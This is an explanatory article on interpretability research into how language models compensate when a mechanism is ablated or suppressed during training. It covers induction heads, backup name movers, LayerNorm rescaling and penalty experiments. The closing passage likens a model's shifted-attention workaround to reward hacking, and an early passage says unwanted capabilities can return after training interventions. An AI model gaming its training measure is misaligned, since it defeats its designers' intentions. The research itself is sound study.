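# How neural networks compensate when an internal mechanism is suppressed during training

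## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A neural network compensates when something during training blocks the internal mechanism it would usually use for an ability, and it learns another one instead. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) report a small case in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text) with a penalty on the attention pattern that such models normally use to copy repeated passages. The pattern weakened, but the models still learned to copy, by reading the same information one position away from the usual place.

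A structure is a measurable internal feature of a network, such as an attention pattern or a type of neuron. A capability is something the network can do, measured by its outputs on a task. Researchers often find that a structure and a capability appear at about the same time in training, which suggests that the capability may depend on the structure. They can test this by preventing the structure from forming. In some experiments the capability disappears too, and in others it survives. How often do networks compensate, and what can we conclude from each outcome?

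The answer has some practical importance because compensation is one way an unwanted capability could come back after someone intervenes during training to keep it out of a model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss such interventions in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and their suggested procedure ends with a check that the capability has not returned.

### Inside a transformer

Many of the experiments concern transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position and does not replace it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

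$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. The attention module, Attn, moves information between positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a block of artificial neurons that transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added, so an experimenter can remove one component's output from the sum and leave the rest running. Any later component can also use what an earlier one added, so there can be several paths between the same input and the same output.

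An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the residual stream by a learned matrix. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and converts the results into weights that are positive and sum to 1. $A_{t,t'}$ denotes the weight that position $t$ gives to position $t'$. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, the output matrix, and adds it to the stream at the current position. The query and key matrices determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it passes on, and either can change without the other.

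After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The training loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model is certain of the right token, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it splits its probability evenly between that token and one other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, saw this loss in small transformers that had learned to choose between the two labels in their context but not yet which of the two was correct. Training lowers the average loss by making small changes to the network's weights, the numbers in its matrices, over many thousands of steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Şahin and colleagues saved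 one every 100 steps, and researchers can use such a series to find when a structure appeared and, separately, when a capability appeared.

### The induction circuit

Much of the evidence on compensation concerns copying, because researchers know the usual mechanism part by part. Take a text that contains "A B" and, some way further on, a second "A". A model that copies will predict "B". It does so in three steps:

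1. A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes there which token that was. The position of B now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms a query from A. The key at B's position contains "preceded by A", so query and key match, and the head puts most of its attention on B.
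3. The value and output matrices of the same head carry the identity of B to the current position and raise B's logit. This is the copying proper.

Nothing here depends on what A and B are, so the circuit also works on random tokens. That makes it easy to measure, since knowledge of the language is no help in predicting random text. The prefix-matching score records how far a head performs step 2. The experimenter draws $s$ random tokens, repeats them without the last one, and computes for each head

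$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

This score is the head's average attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. With $s = 4$ the sequence has seven positions: $r_1\, r_2\, r_3\, r_4\, r_1\, r_2\, r_3$. An induction head should attend from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If a head's weights there are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is 0.8. A head that attended equally to every position up to and including its own would have weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, and a score of about 0.17. A head that put all its attention one position too late would score 0, even if it got all the information needed for copying from that position.

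The score also leaves out step 3. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces internal components back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a measure restricted to the attention pattern was worse than a measure of the whole head at finding the examples that promote induction. A high prefix-matching score is therefore stronger evidence that a head attends to the right position than that it copies.

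Induction heads became a standard test case through *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that the heads form within a short stretch of training, and that in-context learning improves sharply in the same stretch. In-context learning means doing a task from examples in the prompt, without a change of weights. As a rough proxy for it, the paper measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The shared timing suggested that the induction circuit underlies in-context learning in general. Timing alone cannot settle that, so researchers have tested the idea with two quite different kinds of intervention.

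### Ablation and training-time suppression

Ablation replaces the output of a component in a trained network with zeros, an average value, or the component's output on another prompt, and leaves the weights unchanged. For example, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether a Llama model with eight billion parameters (adjustable weights) could recall a list in order. The probability that the model moved from one item to the next item on the list was 0.28 with 50 induction heads ablated, compared with 0.90 with 50 randomly chosen heads ablated.

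Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the behaviour needs the head at that checkpoint, not that the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. Testing that claim requires interfering with the circuit's formation. Olsson and colleagues made the circuit easier to form by building previous-token information into the attention computation, so that a single layer could hold the whole circuit. One-layer models with this change went through the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models never show.

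Training-time suppression is any intervention that keeps a structure from forming while the network is still learning its weights. Singh and colleagues compared it with ablation after training in the same small transformer, which had eight heads in its second layer and learned to label an image from two labelled examples. In the trained network, ablating the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and ablating any other single head had almost no effect. They then retrained the network from scratch eight times, each time with a different second-layer head as the only one active in that layer throughout training. Every head learned the task on its own, although more slowly than all eight together. The single ablations had not revealed that the other seven heads could each learn the task alone.

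### Self-repair and compensation

A trained network can also make up for damage immediately. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues overwrote the output of one attention layer in a language model with seven billion parameters. A later attention layer then contributed more to the model's answer than it had in the intact network. No weights had changed. The later layer computed a different output because its input was different, all within one forward pass (a single run from prompt to prediction). This is called self-repair, and it is usually partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect self-repair for many individual attention heads in the later layers.

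Redundancy is easy to confuse with compensation. It means that several components of a network can each do the same job, whether or not anything is damaged. In the network Singh and colleagues studied, the weaker induction heads together reached about 98% accuracy without the strongest one. They were already contributing and did not have to react to its removal.

Compensation proper involves weight updates. The network learns an alternative during training because the usual structure is unavailable, and this may take thousands of steps.

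Self-repair is therefore only suggestive evidence about compensation during training. The layer that makes up for an ablated one learned its weights in a network where the usual structure was present. Its function may even depend on that structure, for example if it learned to correct the structure's errors. If the structure never forms, the backup may not form either. Failure after ablation doesn't show that compensation during training is impossible, because the network's weights were not adjusted after the head was removed. The same architecture trained from the start without that head might perform well. Self-repair does show that a second component in the architecture can do part of the work, which makes it more plausible that training could produce one.

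### Three forms of compensation

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the forms compensation can take. Suppose a network learns to decide whether a string of round brackets is balanced, and normally does so using one attention head that links each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket.

If researchers hold that head's output at zero throughout training, another head may come to draw the same links. In this case, called relocation, the same structure forms in other components. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a possible parallel in real models. In a language model with 160 million parameters, some heads lost much of their induction score while others gained, which the paper calls "compensatory behavior". In a model with 14 million parameters, the heads' scores mostly moved in the same direction. The simultaneous losses and gains in the larger model are what relocation would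 look like, but they don't prove that one caused the other.

Suppose instead that the researchers penalize the linking pattern in every head, which rules out relocation. The network might then keep a running count, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and reject any string whose count drops below zero or does not finish at zero. This is re-implementation, because the network gives the same verdict as before on every string but uses a different internal pattern. The copying models from the beginning of this section, which read from one position further on, appear to be another example.

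Under the same penalty, the network might also learn a different algorithm, which compares the total number of opening brackets with the total number of closing ones. This algorithm correctly accepts "(())" and rejects "(()", but it also accepts ")(", which is not balanced. If the training strings contain few cases like this, the mistake increases the loss only slightly, and accuracy on similar test strings will look like full compensation.

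Different forms of compensation therefore require different measurements. To detect relocation, researchers must look for the structure in all components, not only in the one they blocked. To detect a different algorithm, they need inputs on which the two algorithms give different outputs, and they usually have to construct these inputs. Singh and colleagues took a step toward this by withholding some image classes and some pairs of labels from training. The unseen classes tested whether the matching was general, and the unseen pairs tested whether the copying was general.

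### Whether training still rewards the mechanism

Suppression can leave the reward for a mechanism in place or take it away. In ordinary text, copying pays. Whenever "A B" has occurred and A returns, a model that predicts B will often be right, and its loss falls. A penalty on the attention pattern does not alter this. It only adds a term:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{mean prefix-matching score of all heads}$$

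The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every successful copy still lowers the prediction loss, whichever mechanism produces it, so training continues to favour any mechanism the penalty doesn't cover. The same holds when an experimenter switches heads off during training, because the task still requires the computation those heads would have done.

Şahin and colleagues tried the other approach after their penalty failed to stop the copying. They excluded from the loss every position where a model could predict the right token by copying it from an earlier matching pair. In "A B … A B", for example, the second B is excluded. This removed 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss, although the model still received them as context. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of individual tokens in training and could almost entirely prevent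 induction heads from forming.

The loss or survival of a capability can each be interpreted in more than one way, depending on whether training still rewards that capability. If it does and the capability is missing, the network has found no adequate substitute for the suppressed mechanism despite steady pressure to find one. If training no longer rewards copying, the absence of copying is not a failure to compensate. The informative test is therefore a capability that training still rewards and that researchers had believed to depend on the suppressed structure. Şahin and colleagues tested the ability to pick up a task from a few examples when the answer does not appear in the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

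## Ablating trained networks: self-repair and backup components

One of the first detailed examples of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a language model released by OpenAI in 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in this example. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

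Some of the model's attention heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three heads in the later layers, called name movers, then attend to the remaining name and raise its logit. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their average outputs on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had the largest direct influence on the right answer.

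They then searched the damaged network for heads with a direct influence on the answer, and named the eight strongest ones "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied the subject, which is the wrong name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, about 11%, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact network. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57, about half the backups' gain, perhaps because other components adjusted in turn.

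The response also depended on which heads were missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. They then ranked the remaining heads by how much more important each became after the removal. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 when the name movers were removed, but only 0.40 when the matched sets were removed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The backups therefore compensate for the loss of the name movers in particular, not for damage in general.

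### Direct and total effect

To say how much of a loss a network repairs, we need to know how large the loss would have been without repair. McGrath and colleagues separate two quantities for this purpose. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact network. The total effect is the change when all later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. As long as the scaling at the end of the network stays fixed, the logit is a sum of the components' contributions, so the difference between the two effects is easy to calculate:

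$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{j} \left(d_j^{\text{ablated}} - d_j^{\text{intact}}\right), \qquad \text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{compensation}$$

Here $d_j$ is what a later component $j$ adds directly to the answer's logit. The following invented example shows a head with a direct effect of 2 logits and a total effect of only 0.8:

| Component | Contribution in the intact network | Contribution after ablation | Change |
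|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| A later head | 0.3 | 1.0 | +0.7 |
| A later MLP | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Answer's logit | 6.4 | 5.6 | −0.8 |

The network has made up 1.2 of the 2 lost logits, or 60%. The formula counts both the later head's stronger support for the answer and the MLP's weaker opposition to it as compensation. It also gives a net figure, so if the ablation had damaged another component that relied on the ablated head, that loss would have cancelled some of the gains.

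McGrath and colleagues applied these definitions to a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. To complete a prompt, the model has to supply a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each layer in turn by replacing its output with its output on other prompts from the collection, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

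In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. It came from the same two sources as in the table. Later attention layers increased their contribution, which is the Hydra effect proper. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less once the attention layer promoting that token was ablated. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with depth, and for ablations at layer 23 they provided almost all of it. At that layer, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation.

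Early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer because they prepare information for other layers, but ablating them did great damage. Measuring direct effects therefore reveals little about repair after such an ablation. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) used another measure on tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data. It compared the prediction immediately after an altered layer with the final prediction. In the model TabPFN(2.5), performance sometimes recovered after a large initial drop, but typically not when the altered layer was early.

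Wang and colleagues suspected that networks develop backup components because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network at each step so that it learns not to rely on any single part. But the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, also showed self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for it. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that ordinary training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does.

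### Repair on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts, and the Chinchilla study removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the effect holds for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B, an openly available model with one billion parameters, one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. They ran similar tests on other models, including others in the Pythia family, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Because most heads matter for only a few tokens, Rushing and Nanda often focused on the 2% of tokens where a head had its largest direct effect.

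Self-repair occurs for many heads in the later layers, but it is usually incomplete and varies a great deal. When the same head is ablated, the network might repair almost nothing on one token and overcorrect on another, making the prediction better than it was with the head intact. An average repair of, say, 70% can therefore combine very different individual cases.

#### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

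One source of repair involves no backup component at all. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. The repair works as follows:

1. A head that strongly supports the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream smaller.
2. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, $S'$.
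3. Everything that remains in the stream, including the other components' support for the right token, comes out slightly larger.

For a head with only LayerNorm after it, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A change of 2% in the scale has hidden more than half of the loss, because it acts on the whole logit.

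It is unclear how much self-repair this rescaling explains in practice. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on average across many layers, it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 30% as an upper figure for the share of self-repair it explains, which is a different quantity. For the head in the table, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.6 logits, or half of the repair, while 30% of the repair would be 0.36 logits. They advise treating the estimate as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

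The figure also depends on the ablation method. Replacing a head's output with zeros can shrink the residual stream more than replacing it with the head's output from other text. For one head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where only LayerNorm could respond, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. An experimenter could easily mistake this for the effect of a strong backup component.

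However, LayerNorm does not explain the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues kept the LayerNorm scales fixed at their values in the intact network, the backups still showed about 80% of their growth in importance.

#### Neurons that stop opposing the answer

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. Suppose an attention head adds 1 logit to a token, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. This partial cancellation is called erasure. If we ablate the head, the neuron's subtraction disappears too, so the head's total effect is only 0.3 logits, although its direct effect was 1. Rushing and Nanda call the difference anti-erasure.

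A small number of neurons can account for much of this repair. On over 40% of the selected tokens in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect, though it was not always the same neuron. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed a little, in both directions, and these changes partly cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda give no overall share for anti-erasure because small differences in the experimental setup could alter the figure.

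### Do backups switch on?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components already respond to the target component before it is ablated, and that ablation only changes what they respond to. If so, the term "backup" is misleading, because it suggests a component that starts responding only when another fails.

They studied four language models with between seven and nine billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. In each model they located one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved their activation in steps from its normal value toward the value it takes on the opposite statement. A number $\lambda$ records the position: +1 is the normal value, 0 the midpoint and −1 the opposite value. They then measured how the contribution $E_r$ of each later component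 changed, and described it with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution at the midpoint, and the slope $\gamma_r$ describes how that contribution changes with the signal from the earlier neurons. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat at first and then rise, whereas that of a component connected all along would change gradually from the start.

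The data fitted the gradual pattern well. Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the signal faded. Lines fitted at three positions also predicted the contributions at positions in between, but this shows only that the response is smooth, not that it is linear. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the compensation examined here, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate on general text.

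Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the names task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a straight line, all with negative slopes. They conclude that the supposed backups already opposed the answer and opposed it less after the ablation. But a head that already helps, and helps more when the signal weakens, also has a negative slope, so the slope alone does not establish that a head opposed the answer in the intact network. The backup name movers in Gong and colleagues' experiment behaved this way, with a combined contribution that was positive both before and after the ablation.

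This distinction matters for compensation during training because a neuron that only stops subtracting from the answer can't produce the answer itself. It therefore gives little reason to expect that a network could learn the task without the original head. A backup name mover gives more reason, because it copies the missing name. The evidence from the four larger models comes from a single true/false task, and from components that Ahmad and colleagues selected because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. We can't infer from it which kind is more common in language models generally.

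### The iterative-inference explanation

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative-inference hypothesis as a broader reason why several components might be able to do the same job. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a provisional answer that each layer slightly improves. Several heads in different layers may be able to perform the same step. The earliest one performs it and writes a signal that the step is complete, which keeps the later heads from repeating it. Without the first head, the stream still indicates that the step is needed, and a later head performs it. Self-repair would then be a by-product of the network's normal operation, and training would not need to prepare the network for damage.

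Some experiments support the idea that a head's output includes a signal that the work is done. Feeding a head's own output back into its input made some heads contribute less, as we would expect if they read such a signal, but made others contribute more. Giving the backup name movers the input that the name movers normally receive caused the backups to start moving names. On more varied text, the backups sometimes moved names without any ablation.

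Other evidence points against the hypothesis as a general account. Some circuits have several dependent stages, so a later layer can't easily repeat them. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired. Gong and colleagues later included induction heads in a wider test of their method. Across four groups of mechanisms, the heads that grew in importance after an ablation tended to carry the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. This suggests some repair of copying but doesn't show how much copying survives.

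The question matters here because so many training-time experiments study induction heads. If ablated induction heads are rarely repaired, and a network deprived of them from the start still learns to copy, then self-repair in trained networks is a poor guide to compensation during training. Lack of repair also doesn't imply lack of redundancy, since the small transformer studied by Singh and colleagues had weaker induction heads that were already active. The hypothesis remains speculative. The gradual responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured are compatible with it, but also with other explanations.

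### A second route that copies meaning

In the names task, the backups produce the same answer as the heads they replace. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a case where the remaining route produces a different answer. They distinguish the induction heads described earlier, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

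The researchers distinguished concept induction heads from token induction heads by measuring how each head's output affected the model's predictions. A word like "waxwing" may be split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers took a head's output just before the word was about to be repeated, inserted it while the model processed a prompt without the repetition, and checked which tokens became more likely. If the head raised the probability of "ax", the token after next, it was probably carrying information about the whole word. They identified token induction heads by their effect on the next token in random sequences. Few heads scored among the highest for both types. Token heads mostly attended to the token to be copied next, while concept heads mostly attended to the end of the word.

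Feucht and colleagues then ablated each type in four language models with about seven or eight billion parameters. The models had to reproduce lists of ten words, or give translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7B the results separated clearly:

| Task | Token induction heads ablated | Concept induction heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
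| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |

Either route is sufficient for copying English words, so testing only that task would suggest that neither type of head is needed. When asked to copy a whole sentence with 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased it, leaving out the phrase "not without pleasure" and reordering others but keeping most of the meaning. Llama-3-8B, given a short Python loop to copy, rewrote it in a more compact form with the same purpose.

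After the ablation, the model can still copy in the sense of conveying the same content, but not in the sense of reproducing the exact tokens. The random-token lists show the difference because they have no meaning for the second route to carry. In one respect this resembles what the previous section called a different algorithm, which matches the usual one on common inputs but fails on others. It isn't compensation, however, because no weights changed and both routes were already working in the intact model.

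The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because this number produced paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether, so the second route withstands only limited damage. The effects of ablating token heads were also less clear in Pythia-6.9B than in the other three models.

### When spare routes appear

Feucht and colleagues followed the heads through the checkpoints of two models. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had scored highly as token heads earlier in training, although the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Ablating the finished model can't show whether concept heads develop out of token heads or independently. If they develop out of token heads, suppressing token induction from the beginning of training might remove both routes, even though the ablation results suggest that the second would survive. If they develop independently, the second route should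 survive.

Ablating a series of checkpoints comes closer to suppressing a mechanism during training. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did this to study how Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the models' internal representations of each word with human judgments of how related its meanings were. In a 410-million-parameter model, they picked six attention heads that attended to the clarifying word and disabled the matrices that determine where those heads attend. They repeated this at checkpoints from the beginning to the end of training, and disabled six other heads in the same layers as a control.

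The damage was clearest in the first half of the network. In the final layers, it exceeded the damage from ablating the control heads only at step 1,000 of 143,000. At later checkpoints, the information seems to have reached the final layers in some other way. Rivière and Trott suggest that alternative routes may emerge during training. If so, they would emerge early, soon after the capability begins to improve. But an additional analysis in the same paper suggested that the ablations had a larger effect at later steps. Rivière and Trott did not measure direct effects, so the experiment can't distinguish self-repair from other heads doing the same work.

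Ahmad and colleagues found that one form of self-repair also occurs in versions of their four models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. It must therefore arise during the initial training on text, though the finding doesn't show when.

In a model with 14 million parameters, Rivière and Trott found that ablating one head did more harm early in training, while ablating another head in the same layer did more harm later. Heads can apparently take over work from each other during ordinary training, without any suppression.

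Even a complete series of such ablations would show only which routes exist at each point in training in a network that always had its usual structure available. If GPT-2 had never had its name mover heads, the backup heads might have become the main route, or training might have produced a different mechanism that ablating the finished model could not reveal.

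## Blocking the copying circuit while the data still reward copying

Researchers would have to train GPT-2 again with its name mover heads disabled to find out what it would have learned without them. In 2024, Singh and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on the induction heads of a much smaller transformer, which a laptop can train in about seven minutes.

The network has two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. Each training sequence contains two handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a query character of the same class as one of the two. The network has to give the query's label. The characters come from Omniglot, a standard collection of handwritten letters. The labels are drawn at random from a set of five for every sequence, so memorizing which label belongs to which character doesn't help. The network has to find the matching character and copy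 the label next to it, which is the job of an induction head.

Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy. During training the network soon reaches about 50% by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, and stays there for a long time. Then it improves abruptly and ends at 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues intervened during training by overwriting chosen activations at every step while the remaining weights continued to update. This method, which they call clamping, can switch a head off completely or fix only its attention pattern.

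### Training with one head at a time

The normally trained network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy without its strongest second-layer head, Head 3. When only one head in that layer was active, accuracy was about 98% with Head 3, 75% with Head 2 and about 65% with Head 5.

But each of those heads had learned its weights alongside seven others. When trained alone from the same initial weights, each of the eight reached near-perfect accuracy, so Head 2 could learn to do far better than 75%. This improvement came from weight updates, so it is compensation rather than self-repair.

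The network most likely compensates by moving the mechanism to a different head, since the task still requires matching a character and copying its label. However, a low loss doesn't prove that each retrained head used the usual attention pattern. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues fixed one head's attention entirely on the wrong label and left the other heads free. The network still used the fixed head, by copying both labels from the sequence and then subtracting the wrong one.

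That solution is a re-implementation, since the network gives the same answers through a different pattern. Singh and colleagues suspect that it rarely arises with more than two possible labels unless the network is forced into it. They think this is because a head that attends mostly, but not entirely, to the wrong label works less reliably across different pairs of labels. If they are right, a single head can learn ordinary induction more easily, which favours relocation as the explanation of the retraining results.

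### Do the heads race?

Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone, and it also became the strongest head when all eight trained together. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. The head that learns first would remove most of the error, leaving the others less to learn from. Without that head, the error would remain and keep driving learning in the rest.

How fast a head learns when trained alone explains which head emerges first in the full network better than it explains the order of the others. Head 1, for example, was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest when trained alone. Across five random initializations, heads that learned quickly alone still tended to become stronger in the full network, but this relationship was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy.

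Singh and colleagues also tested whether later heads specialize in what the first one gets wrong. Acting alone, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. If Head 5 had learned to correct Head 3's mistakes, it should have done unusually well on these, but its accuracy was only 56%, compared with 65% overall. These sequences may be harder. However, when the researchers gave every head a perfect attention pattern, so that only the copying could go wrong, Heads 1 and 5 made almost no mistakes on the two labels that Head 3 copied worst. The researchers regard the question as open.

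This uncertainty doesn't affect the single-head result. But that experiment removed only particular heads, so other heads could still form the induction pattern. An intervention to block the pattern would have to act on all heads at once.

### Penalizing the pattern in every head

Şahin and colleagues tried this before choosing loss masking as their main method, and they describe the experiments in an appendix. Their penalty was $\lambda$ times the mean prefix-matching score of all heads. Averaging gives a single induction head little influence on the penalty. In a model with 128 heads, a head with a score of 0.9 raises the mean by only about 0.007, so $\lambda$ must be large enough for such small changes to matter.

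In the first version, Şahin and colleagues computed the score on repeated random tokens, which they ran through the model separately from the training text. The model learned to avoid the pattern on the random sequences, but both the pattern and the copying remained intact on natural language. Researchers normally use this kind of random text to look for induction heads, so the intervention would have appeared to work on the usual test.

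The second version computed the score on the training text itself, at the positions where a model could predict the next token by copying. This lowered the score on both random and natural text, but the model still learned to copy random sequences at both values of $\lambda$ with reported results. Its attention had shifted one position later. In "A B C … A", an ordinary induction head attends from the second A to B, but the penalized model attended to C and still predicted B.

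The penalty does not count attention to C, and the data still rewarded copying.

### How the shifted pattern could work

A head can copy B while attending to C because it reads the whole residual stream at C's position, including anything earlier heads have added there. That position would have to encode that A came two positions earlier, so that the query can match it, and that B came immediately before, so that the head has something to copy.

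*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the ordinary circuit needs two layers because B and the second A initially have no information in common. The same is true of C and the second A. The missing information could reach C as follows:

1. An early previous-token head writes "preceded by A" at B and "preceded by B" at C.
2. A head in the next layer attends from C to B and brings "preceded by A" along. At C, this information now identifies the token two positions back.
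3. A later head uses the second A to find C, reads "preceded by B" there, and raises the logit of B.

An early head that attends two positions back could replace the second step. In either case, the penalty does not apply to the preparatory heads, because their attention does not raise the prefix-matching score.

This account is an inference. Şahin and colleagues show where the model attends, but they do not trace how the information gets there. Singh and colleagues provide some indirect support. When they fixed the second layer's attention patterns in their own network and removed everything the first-layer heads had written, accuracy fell to 55%. Their induction heads were therefore passing on information from earlier heads, as well as what was originally at the attended position. The same test on the penalized model would be more direct. If the explanation is correct, removing the information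 about preceding tokens from what the shifted head copies should stop the copying, even with the head's attention unchanged.

The explanation also predicts a small difference in behaviour. After "A A", an ordinary induction head can attend to the second A, which is preceded by A, and predict a third A. The shifted head would need to attend to the position after the second A, which doesn't exist yet. Repeated random sequences almost never contain this case. The model appears to have re-implemented copying on the test that Şahin and colleagues used, but it may not copy correctly on all inputs.

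### Resetting the heads that form

Şahin and colleagues also tried to destroy induction heads as they appeared. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, they replaced its weights with random ones and continued training. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced about three times as many induction heads as ordinary training.

They counted heads with scores above 0.25 because the procedure reset the weights of any head above 0.3. A head with a score of 0.28, for example, counted as an induction head but escaped the reset. The procedure may have favoured many weak heads over a few strong ones, and Singh and colleagues had found that weak induction heads can add up to a strong effect. But the number of heads doesn't measure how well the model copied, so it can't show that resetting improved copying.

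In another version, Şahin and colleagues also reset the optimizer state for the affected heads. The optimizer turns gradients into weight changes, and its state typically includes running averages of recent gradients. With this added reset, training stalled and the prefix-matching scores of all heads rose. This is poor evidence that copying can be suppressed, because an intervention that stops training will also keep many other capabilities from developing.

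Şahin and colleagues concluded from these failures that they had to change the model's incentives rather than penalize a particular pattern. They compare the shifted attention to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the literal measure it is trained on without doing what its designers wanted. While the training data stayed the same, their models tended to return to some form of copying.

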